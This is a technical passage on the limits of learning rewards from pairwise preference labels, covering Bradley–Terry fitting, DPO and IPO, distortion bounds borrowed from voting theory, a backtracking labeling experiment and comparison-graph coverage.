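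Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the divergence carries over to the trained policy. An infinite gap makes the KL-regularised policy give the worse response with probability zero, whatever the value of β, so the penalty for moving away from the reference policy has no effect on that pair. Real data can cause the same problem without exact labelers, because all the labels on a pair may happen to agree. If labelers prefer one response 80% of the time, three labels on a pair all agree in 52% of cases.

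Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that classic RLHF is less vulnerable than DPO because developers regularise the reward model, which then underfits the labels. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise, though developers can still stop training early. The researchers' alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses the probability of winning instead of the log-odds, which can be infinite. If each outcome in the repair example faces A, B and C equally often, and a comparison with itself counts as half a win, the IPO rewards under exact labels are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. These rewards are finite, so the KL penalty works again. But they are also evenly spaced, and they are the same whether the true rewards are (0, 1, 10) or (0, 9, 10), so IPO does not recover the gaps.

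### How much the noise reveals

Errors can also be informative outside the Bradley–Terry model. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared what a robot can infer about rewards from rational and irrational people. In all three environments it tested, some kinds of irrational behaviour led to better inferences than rational behaviour did, provided the robot had a correct model of the irrationality. That condition is hard to meet, including for pairwise choices.

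A link function turns a difference in reward into a probability of being chosen. In the Bradley–Terry model, it is the logistic function. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that if the learner does not know the link function, even perfect knowledge of the choice probabilities can leave the best policy undetermined. In their example, people prefer the best of three outcomes to the middle one 70% of the time, the middle one to the worst 80% of the time, and the best to the worst 90.3% of the time. Two link functions explain these figures:

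| Link function | Reward of best, middle and worst | Average reward of a gamble: best with probability 0.61, otherwise worst |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.847, 0, −1.386 | −0.024 |
| Straight lines, steeper for gaps below 0.3 | 0.2, 0, −0.3 | +0.005 |

The middle outcome is better than the gamble under the logistic link but worse under the other link. (The paper prints the gamble's two probabilities the other way round, which would make the middle outcome better under both links.) *Sign-SZPO* (2025), a method for learning from preferences with an unknown link function, therefore estimates the sign of a difference in value but not its size.

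An even gamble would not have worked as a counterexample. The middle outcome beats an even gamble between the other two exactly when the gap below it is larger than the gap above it. If the same strictly increasing link function applies to every pair, the larger gap produces the more lopsided choices. In the repair example, the learner could therefore infer from frequencies of 73.1% for B over A and 99.99% for C over B that the rewrite is better at even odds, whatever the link function is. The learner needs the link function's exact form only when the odds are uneven, because the ratio of the gaps then matters.

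But people may not apply the same link function to every pair. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare two improvements to a response: correcting an obvious spelling mistake and replacing dangerously wrong medical advice with accurate advice. Labelers would choose the improved version almost every time in both cases, so a Bradley–Terry fit would treat the improvements as equally important. The example suggests that choice frequencies partly measure how easily people notice a difference, which can have little to do with how much the difference matters.

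*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a general version of this point. If a labeler's sensitivity to reward can vary from pair to pair in ways the learner does not know, any reward that puts the compared responses in the right order can explain the choice frequencies. The true rewards in the repair example could be (0, 9, 10) even though the frequencies are those in the table for (0, 1, 10). The labeler would only have to be nine times less sensitive than the standard model assumes when comparing B with A, and nine times more sensitive when comparing C with B. Without some restriction on how sensitivity varies, noisy choices reveal only the order of the rewards, and a larger reward model or more labels of the same kind would not help.

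Large gaps take many labels to estimate, even from a labeler who follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. At a gap of 9, only about one choice in 8,100 goes to the worse response. With 1,000 labels for such a pair, there is an 88% chance that they all agree, and the fitted gap is then infinite unless other comparisons keep it finite. Estimating a gap with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 510 labels if the gap is 1 and about 810,000 if it is 9.

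*Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives a general lower bound on the probability that all the fitted rewards are finite:

1 − n(n − 1) · (κ/(1 + κ))^L

Here n is the number of outcomes, L is the smallest number of labels on any compared pair, and κ is e raised to the largest reward gap. With three outcomes and a largest gap of 10, the bound reaches 95% at about 105,000 labels per pair. The bound is conservative because it requires a reversal in every pair. With rewards of (0, 1, 10) for A, B and C, Ford's condition mostly requires C to lose at least once, and about 17,700 labels per pair give a 95% chance of that.

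The learner doesn't always need such precision. With 100 labels per pair, C will almost certainly beat B every time, while B will beat A about 73 times, which is enough to favour the rewrite if it has a 50% chance of success. The size of the large gap matters when a full repair is less likely. Under (0, 1, 10), the rewrite is better than the patch if its chance of success exceeds 10%. If the learner knows that the gap between A and B is 1 and sees C win all 1,000 comparisons with B, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that the gap between B and C is above 5.8. The threshold could then be anywhere up to 15%, so the data can't determine whether the agent should attempt a rewrite with a 12% chance of success.

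### When each pair has only one label

These calculations assume many labels on the same pair. Whitfill and Slocum object that real preference datasets usually contain only one label per pair, which gives no frequency to calculate from.

The usual reply is that a reward model learns from many pairs together. Suppose 10,000 prompts each have two answers that differ in the same way, with a true gap of 1, and a Bradley–Terry labeler judges each pair once. The labeler picks the better answer about 7,310 times. A reward model that assigns the same gap to all these pairs will fit a gap of 1, just as it would with 10,000 labels on one pair.

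This works only as well as the model can identify which pairs are alike. If half of the 10,000 pairs have a gap of 0 and the other half a gap of 2, the better answer wins 69% of the time overall. A model that can't tell the two halves apart will fit a gap of 0.80 to every pair, which is wrong for all of them and below their average of 1. *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a way to learn preference strength, adds that a fitted difference is meaningful only between responses or features connected by similar training comparisons.

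One label per pair can also be informative, because each response can appear in many pairs. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) analyses a model in which the rewards of the responses are drawn independently from a normal distribution. A labeler compares each pair once, so 1,000 responses produce 499,500 labels, and each response appears in 999 of the comparisons. Exact labels reveal the complete order. If the labels come from a Bradley–Terry labeler instead, the learner can score each response by its share of wins. When the learner picks the highest-scoring response from any subset, its expected shortfall from the true best in that subset tends to zero as the total number of responses grows.

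Noisy labels have no advantage over exact ones in this setting. Aouad and colleagues prove the same upper limit on the achievable gain in reward whether or not labelers make mistakes, and the guaranteed gain gets arbitrarily close to the same formula in both cases as the data and the KL budget grow. Their policy only has to pick the best response available, and the order of rewards is enough to do that. Because they assume a normal distribution of rewards, a learner could also work out gap sizes from exact labels. For example, a response that beats 97.7% of a large random sample is about two standard deviations above the average. The sizes would then come from the assumed distribution and not from the labels.

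Real reward models rely on a similar but less explicit assumption. Suppose an exact labeler judges 1,000 different pairs, and the reward model can detect only which answer is longer. If the longer answer is better in 731 of them, the model fits a gap of 1 in its favour, whether the true gaps are all 0.01 or all 10. When labels are exact, a finite gap like this measures how well the model can predict the winner, so a trivial but predictable improvement can get a larger gap than an important one that is hard to detect. However, if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, suitably chosen exact comparisons can recover the weights up to scale.

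### Comparisons of gambles

An exact labeler can reveal the gaps if the learner asks about gambles. The learner can offer a choice between B for certain and a gamble that gives C with probability p and A otherwise. As p rises, a labeler who goes by average reward will switch from B to the gamble at p = 0.1 if the rewards of A, B and C are (0, 1, 10), and at p = 0.9 if they are (0, 9, 10). The switching point equals the gap between A and B divided by the gap between A and C. Each answer can halve the range of possible switching points, so seven answers determine it to within 0.01. With a Bradley–Terry labeler who compares the outcomes themselves, the learner would need hundreds of thousands of answers to measure the gap of 9 well.

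This is the idea behind expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. If a person's choices between gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions, they act as if they are maximising the average of some numerical utility. The choices determine that utility up to a shift and a positive scale factor. In the repair example, we can arbitrarily set A to 0 and C to 10, and the labeler's choices then determine the value of B.

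Skalse and colleagues apply this result to rewards in Theorem 3.12. If a labeler compares gambles over complete trajectories by their average return, the choices determine everything about the reward that Bradley–Terry comparisons of single trajectories determine in Theorem 3.9, except its scale.

Labelers might also reveal something about gambles without being asked to compare them. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a segment by its regret, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones available. In their example, if a win is worth 11, such a labeler prefers the risky action to the safe one even when the risky action lost. If a win is worth 9, the labeler prefers the safe action even when the risky action won. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited choices of this kind identify the set of optimal policies, with or without noise. However, the labelers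 would have to know the odds and the best decisions, and judge the agent's decision instead of its luck.

If a labeler only compares gambles over a language model's responses to the same prompt, the labeler's choices determine the relative sizes of the reward gaps within each prompt, but each prompt still has its own unit of reward and zero point. A common unit requires gambles that span prompts, such as a choice between a 0.1 probability of improving the answer to a medical question and a certain improvement to the wording of a poem.

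## What missing gap sizes cost when a policy must trade one prompt against another

If exact labels cover every pair of responses and the policy is free to give the best response to each prompt, a developer can reach the highest possible average reward knowing only the order of the responses. In this case, the developer doesn't need gap sizes or a common unit of reward.

Real policies lack that freedom for several reasons. An action can have random outcomes, as when the coding agent chose between a patch and a rewrite. A network has limited capacity, so it may treat two prompts alike even though they need different responses. A KL budget covers all prompts together, so moving probability on one prompt leaves less room to move it on another.

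Suppose there are three prompts, each with two responses that the reference policy produces equally often. The better response has a true reward that is higher by 100 on the first prompt and by 0.2 on each of the other two. The KL budget averages 0.11 per prompt, or 0.33 in total.

| How the policy spends the budget | Probability of the better response on each prompt | Gain in total reward over the reference policy |
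|---|---|---|
| Equally on all three prompts | 0.731, 0.731, 0.731 | 23.2 |
| In the best possible way | 0.883, 0.501, 0.501 | 38.3 |
| Entirely on the second prompt | 0.500, 0.883, 0.500 | 0.08 |

Exact labels give no reason to prefer any of these rows. With a separate budget for each prompt, the policy would not have to trade one prompt against another, but the gaps would still matter for any prompt with three or more responses. If the rewards are (0, 1, 10), the policy should move probability from the middle response to the best one, while if they are (0, 9, 10), it should mostly move probability away from the worst.

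### Why no algorithm can always choose correctly

The gaps of 100, 0.2 and 0.2 come from Whitfill and Slocum, who use them to compare two models. Model A removes a dangerous error from a medical answer, a gain of 100. Model B slightly improves the spelling and style of two other answers, a gain of 0.2 each. B gives the better response on two of the three prompts, but A's total gain is 99.6 larger.

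Theorem 4.1 shows that no algorithm given only which response is better can select the best available model in every case. The proof uses two models and two prompts. Model 1 is better on the first prompt and model 2 on the second. In one world the gaps are 3 and 1, so model 1 is better overall. In another they are 1 and 3, so model 2 is better overall. An exact labeler gives the same answers in both worlds, so the algorithm receives the same data and returns the same model, which is the wrong one in one of the two worlds. This argument does not depend on disagreement between people, because the only preferences involved are the developer's own.

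The argument also covers labelers who compare gambles between responses to the same prompt, since each prompt still has its own unit of reward. Whitfill and Slocum's Theorem A.2 states what the developer would have to know. Two rewards rank all policies identically if and only if

r₁(x,y) = a · r₂(x,y) + b(x)

for a single positive number a and any prompt-level shift b(x). The zero points can differ between prompts, but the unit has to be the same for all of them.

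A Bradley–Terry labeler with the same temperature on every prompt provides such a unit. At T = 1, this labeler would choose the corrected medical answer almost every time and each small improvement only 55% of the time. These frequencies are enough to favour model A. The theorem applies to data in which each comparison has one fixed answer. It is relevant to noisy data only to the extent that choice frequencies fail to measure importance. Whitfill and Slocum believe that choice frequencies do fail in this way.

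One experiment tracked the DPO loss on 100 held-out comparisons during a training run to check whether training makes trade-offs between prompts. The average loss fell, but 27% of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than they started with. This fits the theory but doesn't prove that the model had to sacrifice those prompts, because the loss on a held-out comparison can also rise when the model generalises badly from its training data.

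### Post-training as an election among capabilities

Theorem 4.1 does not show how much reward a policy loses by making the wrong choice. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) derive a bound on this loss using a simple model of post-training, the stage after a language model's initial training on text.

The analysis assumes that the pretrained model already contains a fixed set S of capabilities, called circuits. Each capability is a way of answering any prompt, such as replying directly or working slowly and rechecking each step. Post-training changes only which capability handles which prompt, through two functions. The function φ assigns each prompt to one of a limited number of internal representations, and g assigns each representation to a capability or to a random mixture of several. Prompts that share a representation get the same capability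 or mixture. Because there are far more prompts than representations, the model can't give every prompt its ideal capability.

Zhao and colleagues support this picture by citing evidence that reinforcement learning on a single example can work well, that training on flawed reasoning traces still improves models, and that base models already show the behaviours associated with reasoning. The labeler in their model makes no mistakes and can compare the outputs of any two capabilities on any prompt, any number of times. Old data, noise and missing comparisons therefore can't cause any remaining loss.

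The analysis treats the problem as an election. Prompts are the voters, capabilities are the candidates, and the prompts that share a representation form an electoral district that must elect one candidate or a lottery over several. Researchers who study voting measure the cost of knowing only the voters' rankings by the distortion:

distortion = highest achievable average reward / average reward of the learned policy

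The distortion of a method is the largest value of this ratio over the rewards that fit the rankings. A value of 1 means the method always gets all of the achievable reward, and a value of 5 means it can end up with only a fifth of it.

### A strategy that is good everywhere and best nowhere

The Borda count is a voting rule in which each voter ranks m candidates and gives m − 1 points to their first choice, m − 2 to the second, and so on down to 0 for the last. The candidate with the most points wins. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) restates a 2023 result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that links this rule to reward learning. Fitting one Bradley–Terry score per candidate to the pooled comparisons of all voters, with every pair compared equally often, ranks the candidates in the same order as the Borda count.

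Suppose a model has three capabilities and can't tell three prompts apart, so it must use the same capability for all of them. The rewards below reproduce the totals and Borda scores of Zhao and colleagues' Example 3.2, with its two free parameters set to 0.1 and 0.9.

| Capability | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total reward | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
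| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

C has the highest total, but it comes second on every prompt and so gets one point each time. A comes first twice and gets the most points. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the nine exact comparisons gives scores of 0.47 for A, 0 for C and −0.47 for B. The scores are finite because A beats C on two prompts and loses on the third, but they measure how often each capability wins, not by how much. Choosing A gives a total of 2 instead of 2.7, which is lower by a factor of 1.35.

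A different rule would not solve the problem. If C had a reward of 0.1 on every prompt instead of 0.9, all nine comparisons would have the same winners, but C's total would be only 0.3, and a learner who always chose C would lose a factor of 6.7. Always choosing A never loses more than a factor of 1.5, as long as A and B have the rewards in the table and C's reward is between 0 and 1. The Borda count picks A, which is the cautious choice here even though it is wrong when C's reward is 0.9.

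Critics usually fault the rule for the opposite tendency. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of voting ideas in machine learning, lists among the rule's flaws that it can put broad second-choice support above a majority's strong preference. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), three people out of five rank blue above red above green, and the other two rank red above green above blue. Red wins by 7 points to 6, although most people prefer blue. Both complaints arise because the rule takes off one point for every step down a ranking, however large or small the gap.

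### The lower bound and its proof

Theorem 3.3 extends the example to every pretrained model and every algorithm. If the prompts greatly outnumber both the capabilities and the representations, there is always a true reward for which the algorithm's distortion is at least a constant times √|S|, even with exact labels, where |S| is the number of capabilities. This bound holds even if all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the rewards of the capabilities add up to 1 on each prompt.

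The proof constructs the unfavourable reward in four steps:

1. Divide the prompts into k groups in such a way that no available φ can separate them. Whichever φ the model learns, each representation then receives about the same number of prompts from every group. Zhao and colleagues show that, with enough prompts, a random division has a positive chance of this property, so a suitable division exists.
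2. Let the prompts in group 1 rank capability 1 first, those in group 2 rank capability 2 first, and so on, with the remaining capabilities in a fixed order. The algorithm sees these rankings and nothing else.
3. Run the algorithm. At each representation, the probabilities of the first k capabilities add up to at most 1, so at least one of them has a probability of at most 1/k.
4. Choose the true reward so that this neglected capability is the one that matters. For the prompts that rank it first, it earns nearly 1 and everything else earns nearly 0. For all the other prompts at that representation, every capability earns about 1/|S|, with tiny differences that preserve the rankings.

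The last step can choose the reward based on what the algorithm did because that choice doesn't change the rankings. The algorithm would have returned the same policy if this had been the true reward from the start.

With 100 capabilities, ten groups and a single representation, a tenth of the prompts have something at stake. The learned policy uses the right capability on them at most a tenth of the time, which contributes at most 0.01 to its average reward. The other 90% of prompts earn 0.01 each, which adds 0.009, for a total of at most 0.019. A policy that always used the neglected capability would earn 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109, about 5.7 times as much. With 10,000 capabilities and 100 groups, the ratio is about 51.

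The full version of the theorem, in which |Q| is the number of prompts, |Z| the number of representations and |Φ| the number of functions φ that the model could learn, gives a bound proportional to the smaller of

√|S| and |Q| / (√(|Q|(log|Φ| + |Z|)) + |Z|)

For a million prompts, with |Z| and log|Φ| both at 1,000, the second expression is about 22, so it becomes the limit once there are more than about 480 capabilities. If the model represented every prompt separately, the second expression would fall below 1 and the bound would vanish, as it should, because the policy could then choose for each prompt independently. Zhao and colleagues use the number of capabilities as a measure of a model's complexity and note that the loss grows with it. But a more complex model will usually distinguish more prompts too, which lowers the bound.

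### Noise that reveals ratios instead of differences

Noisy choices can reveal gap sizes, so one might expect a Bradley–Terry labeler to remove the problem. In Theorem 3.4, Zhao and colleagues prove that it depends on how reward enters the formula. They use a version of the Bradley–Terry model with linear scores:

P(y chosen over y′) = r(x,y) / (r(x,y) + r(x,y′))

If the labeler picks each response with probability proportional to its reward r, the choices follow the usual logistic formula with log r in place of r. The labeler then picks the better response 90% of the time whether the rewards are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.009 and 0.001, while the standard formula would give 69.0% and 50.2%. The ratios between rewards on the same prompt can therefore be recovered from the comparisons, but the size of the gaps between them cannot. The prompt-level shift b(x) is harmless in the standard model, but here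 it is added to log r, so it multiplies the rewards and changes the prompt's weight relative to others.

The proof follows the earlier one, except that the final step makes the rewards almost zero on every prompt outside the neglected group. With 100 capabilities and 100 groups, the learned policy gets a reward of about 0.01 on 1% of the prompts and almost none elsewhere, while the best policy gets about 1 on that 1%. The best policy's reward is therefore about 100 times the learned policy's. In general, the bound grows in proportion to |S|, up to logarithmic factors.

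Theorem 3.4 has a worse bound than Theorem 3.3, even though its labels are more informative, because Theorem 3.3 requires the rewards on each prompt to add up to 1 and Theorem 3.4 doesn't. With that requirement, the ratios would determine every reward exactly and there would be no loss.

Neither theorem applies to a labeler who follows the standard Bradley–Terry model at a known temperature, because reward differences can be recovered from that labeler's choices in the same unit on every prompt. In the three-prompt example, this labeler at T = 1 picks C over A 55% of the time on average across the prompts, because C's narrow losses on prompts 1 and 2 are close to coin tosses and its win on prompt 3 is clearer. A single set of scores fitted to these choices ranks C first. At T = 0.05 the labeler makes almost no mistakes, and A ranks first again.

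Gölz and colleagues prove a general version of this pattern. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the distortion of the Borda count is at most

((1/(2T)) · (1 + e^(−1/T)) / (1 − e^(−1/T)))²

for any number of candidates. The limit is 1.17 at T = 1 and 25 at T = 0.1. Their voters are people who disagree, but the calculation is the same for prompts that must share a capability. As long as the noise is substantial and has the right form, a larger number of capabilities does no damage. Zhao and colleagues reply that developers can't verify the form of the noise, and doubt that noise is informative about the value of a reasoning strategy.

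### Correct answers with and without backtracking

Reasoning strategies are their main practical example. A model that backtracks, meaning it stops to recheck or redo a step, catches some mistakes but gives longer answers. When Zhao and colleagues examined DeepSeek R1's answers to ten problems, most of the backtracking turned out to be unnecessary. They conclude that models can't tell in advance when they will need to backtrack, so backtracking is a general habit that post-training strengthens or weakens across many prompts at once. That would make it a real-life counterpart of capability C.

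They then tested whether preference labels would discourage backtracking. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 50 questions each from MATH, a set of competition problems, and LiveBench, a mixed benchmark, ten times per question. From the correct answers to a question, they picked one that backtracked and one that didn't, and had Gemini 2.0 Pro compare them as the labeler. They used two sets of instructions. The standard set closely followed the instructions OpenAI gave its labelers for early RLHF. In the short set, they told the labeler that both solutions were correct and asked which was better.

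| Labeler and pairs | Instructions | LiveBench: backtracking / direct answer preferred | MATH: backtracking / direct answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro, longest backtracking against shortest direct answer | Standard | 41% / 52% | 22% / 78% |
| | Short | 30% / 70% | 6% / 94% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro, shortest answer of each kind | Standard | 44% / 56% | 28% / 72% |
| | Short | 30% / 70% | 22% / 78% |
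| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as labeler | Standard | 19% / 74% | 28% / 72% |
| | Short | 19% / 78% | 22% / 78% |

The direct answer came out ahead in all twelve comparisons, including those that limited the difference in length, but the samples are small. The LiveBench percentages are consistent with a set of only 27 pairs. If so, 41% against 52% means 11 pairs against 14, a difference that chance could easily produce.

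The test is weak evidence about people. Both labelers were language models from the same family as the model that wrote the answers, and the test didn't check their labels against human ones. The standard instructions also told the labeler to value answers that are not "overly long or rambling", so the result was partly built into the instructions. If labelers see only a final answer and not the reasoning behind it, they can't penalise backtracking directly.

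The test also includes only pairs where both answers are correct, so it leaves out the cases in which backtracking helps. Whether labels discourage backtracking overall depends on how common those cases are. Suppose direct answers solve 60% of problems, and backtracking solves those and another 30%. A correct answer is worth 1, and the extra length always reduces the reward by 0.1. The direct answer then wins by 0.1 on the 60% that both solve and on the 10% that neither does, so it wins 70% of the comparisons. Backtracking wins the other 30% by 0.9 each. Its average reward is 0.8, against 0.6 for direct answers, but a learner that sees only which answer won each comparison would train the model to answer directly.

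### How much is lost in ordinary cases

The theorems describe the worst reward that fits the labels, and real rewards don't arrange themselves to exploit whatever an algorithm neglected. When a policy has to use one of two strategies on all prompts, one can write down exactly when the order misleads. If A gives the better response on a share p of the prompts, its average advantage over B is

p × (average gap where A wins) − (1 − p) × (average gap where B wins)

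If the average gap is the same whichever strategy wins, the strategy that wins more often is also the better one, so the labels are enough to choose it. But a strategy that wins often by a little and loses rarely by a lot can be the worse one, as direct answers were in the example above.

One experiment gives a rough idea of how often this happens. Whitfill and Slocum asked labelers to compare two models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for the labelers to judge each model as a whole. Given only which response was better on each prompt, DPO favoured the labeler's preferred model in 83% of 401 cases. A version that also used the sizes of the gaps, which the labelers expressed as amounts of money, did so in 90%. The 7-point difference is a reasonable estimate of how much the sizes helped here, since the labelers' inconsistencies lowered both figures.

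If the reward gaps between two models on three prompts are independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, the model that wins on more prompts has the higher total reward 84% of the time. With many prompts, this falls to 79%, and choosing the model with more wins captures 80% of the improvement over a coin toss that knowing the gap sizes would allow. The share is lower when a few prompts matter far more than the rest. If one prompt in ten has a gap of 10 and the others have gaps of 0.1, with either model equally likely to win each prompt, counting wins captures only 34%. A chatbot that mostly handles small talk but occasionally gets a medical emergency may be closer to this second case.

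Results on voting are similar. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, note that the Borda count has unbounded worst-case distortion when an election has a single winner, but that numerical experiments from 2019 found it close to optimal when the output is a full ranking. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) attributes the exponentially large distortion that earlier work found when people disagree to a mismatch between the reference policy and the source of the compared responses, not to RLHF itself.

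One weakness of distortion as a measure is that, like any ratio of average rewards, it depends on the reward's zero point. In the example with 100 capabilities, adding 9 to every reward would lower the ratio from 5.7 to 1.01. The bounds of √|S| and |S| therefore have practical meaning only if a reward of zero means that a response has no value.

The routing model also simplifies by ruling out new capabilities, so the bounds have little bearing on training that creates them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* repeats a more general caution from Dai and Fleisig: an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model's possible outputs form a vast, structured space, and the model changes as developers collect data. A reward model can use that structure to generalise between similar responses, which a voting rule can't do. Theorem 4.1 still applies, however, because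 its proof needs only two models and no assumption about how they work.

A more fundamental objection is that average reward may be the wrong target. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that preference learning should be judged by win rate, the probability that a policy's response beats a competitor's, on the grounds that preference data supports no other goal. Comparisons measure win rates directly, so a developer who adopts this target does not need gap sizes. But that developer must also prefer the model with two small improvements in spelling and style to the one that corrects the dangerous medical answer, because the first model wins on two of the three prompts.

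## Responses and features that the comparisons do not cover

The worst cases in the previous section assumed labels on every pair of responses. Real datasets contain a tiny fraction of the possible pairs, often just one per prompt. Many reward gaps therefore remain unknown even with a Bradley–Terry labeler, whose choices reveal the size of the gap between any two responses they compare.

### The comparison graph

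Draw each response to a prompt as a point, and join two points with a line if a labeler compared them. The result is the comparison graph. Suppose a prompt has four responses, A, B, C and D, with true rewards of 1, 0, 4 and 3. A Bradley–Terry labeler compares A with B and C with D any number of times, and picks the better response 73.1% of the time in both pairs. The learner can conclude that A is 1 above B and C is 1 above D. It learns nothing about how the two pairs compare, so all of these scores fit equally well:

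| Fitted scores of A, B, C, D | Highest-scoring response | True average reward of the KL-regularised policy, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 4, 3 | C | 3.59 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | A and C tie | 2.23 |
| 1, 0, −2, −3 | A | 0.87 |

If the reference policy gives all four responses equally often, its average reward is 2. Training on the scores in the last row therefore makes the policy worse, even though those scores reproduce every choice frequency in the data. If the scores can move independently and start equal, gradient descent ends at the middle row, because each label raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the same amount, which keeps each pair's average fixed.

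*Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) describes the same freedom to shift rewards in terms of strengths, which are e raised to the reward. If no comparison links two groups of responses, doubling every strength in one group leaves the likelihood unchanged. This adds log 2, or about 0.69, to each reward in that group.

The number of free shifts equals the number of zero eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian. This matrix has the number of comparisons involving each response on the diagonal, and minus the number of comparisons between each pair everywhere else. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* notes that the Laplacian of a connected graph has a single zero eigenvalue, which corresponds to adding the same constant to every reward. Each additional disconnected part of a graph adds another zero eigenvalue.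 With one comparison per compared pair, the graph above has eigenvalues of 0, 0, 2 and 2. Adding one comparison between B and C removes the harmful shift, and the eigenvalues become 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41.

How precisely the learner can then estimate a gap depends on the routes between the two responses. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, treat the graph as an electrical network in which a pair with m comparisons is a resistor of 1/m. For n responses, they prove that with high probability the error in every estimated gap is at most a constant times

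√(R log n) + (log n)²/λ₂

Here R is the effective resistance between the two responses, and λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian. The result requires the true rewards to stay within a fixed range and λ₂ to grow faster than (log n)².

Suppose the labeler compares A with B, B with C, and C with D 100 times each. The resistance between A and D is then 3/100. If the four responses are almost equally good, the estimated gap between A and D has a standard error of about 0.35. Comparing A directly with D another 100 times reduces the resistance to 3/400 and the standard error to 0.17. But if only one compared pair links two large groups of responses, collecting more labels inside each group cannot reduce the resistance between the groups below that of the link.

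A connected graph of comparisons gives the learner less information about the ranking when the labeler is exact. Suppose A beats both B and C, and nobody compares B with C. *ResponseRank* points out that a learner who knows that A is strongly preferred to C but only weakly to B can infer that B is better than C. The learner can get these strengths from a Bradley–Terry labeler's choice frequencies, for example if the labeler picks A over C 95.3% of the time and A over B 73.1% of the time. An exact labeler picks A every time in both comparisons, so B and C could be in either order. With exact labels, the learner can identify the best response only if every other response has lost at least once, and the full order only if the labeler has compared every pair of neighbours in the ranking.

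### Features that always change together

With one pair per prompt, the graph for each prompt is a single line joining the two compared responses, and every other possible response is an isolated point. Adding prompts adds more separate lines. A reward model can estimate rewards for the other responses only because it scores them by features they share with the compared ones.

Take again a reward that is a weighted sum of features, r(x,y) = θ·φ(x,y), with features φ and weights θ. Comparisons depend only on the difference z = φ(x,y) − φ(x,y′). The following matrix summarises which differences occur in n comparisons:

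Σ = (1/n) · (z₁z₁ᵀ + z₂z₂ᵀ + … + z_n z_nᵀ)

Σ is usually called the covariance matrix of the differences. If Σv = 0 for some change v to the weights θ, then v·z = 0 for the feature difference z of every compared pair, so adding v to θ changes none of the choice probabilities.

Suppose the features are length and accuracy, and the true weights are (0, 1), so only accuracy matters. In every compared pair, one response is one unit longer and one unit more accurate than the other. Then every z is (1, 1), and

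Σ = [[1, 1], [1, 1]]

This matrix has an eigenvalue of 2 in the direction (1, 1) and an eigenvalue of 0 in the direction (1, −1). Comparisons determine the sum of the weights but not how it splits between length and accuracy. The weights (0, 1), (1, 0) and (3, −2) all fit, even though the last penalises accuracy. Gradient descent from zero ends at (0.5, 0.5).

The policy now chooses between a response of length 1 and accuracy 1 and a padded response of length 3 and accuracy 0.5. The true rewards are 1 and 0.5, but the fitted rewards are 1 and 1.75, so the policy learns to pad. The labels contained no mistakes, so a more accurate labeler would not have removed the ambiguity.

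Shared features can also help determine the reward of a response that no labeler saw. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). If labelers compare only the first two, the difference in features is (½, −½), which is also the difference between the second and the third. A reward that is linear in these features and puts the second response 1 above the first must therefore put the third 1 above the second. With β = 1 and a reference policy that gives each response a third of the time, the trained policy gives them 9%, 24% and 67% of the time. The second response wins every comparison but becomes less likely, because the third becomes more likely. This is the right policy if the true reward is linear in these features, but the comparisons don't test that assumption.

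The comparison graph is a special case of the feature model. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, observe that if each response has its own feature, Σ is the graph's Laplacian divided by n. Two unconnected groups of responses and two inseparable features are therefore the same problem, because in both cases Σ has a zero eigenvalue in a direction that affects the policy.

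Pukdee and colleagues extend the idea to reward models of any form with a quantity they call the connectivity degree. For any two candidate rewards, they divide the rewards' disagreement on the compared pairs by their disagreement on the responses for which the developer will use the model. The connectivity degree is the lowest value of this ratio. When it is close to zero, two rewards can agree on the data and still diverge on the responses for which the model will be used. Their bound on the error in reward gaps is inversely proportional to the connectivity degree.

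To test this on real data, they fitted four linear reward models to frozen features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each using 10,000 pairs from a different dataset. They evaluated all four models on pairs from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset, using new labels from another reward model.

| Training data | Connectivity to the test pairs (× 10⁻⁴) | Average fitted margin | Accuracy |
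|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| SHP | 15.14 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with the lowest connectivity, both focused on safety, produced the least accurate models, even though their margins were larger than SHP's. But ranking all four datasets by connectivity doesn't match their ranking by accuracy, and they differ in many ways besides coverage, including who labeled them. In synthetic experiments with a known reward, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low and could still be poor when it was high.

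### An error bound in the data's own units

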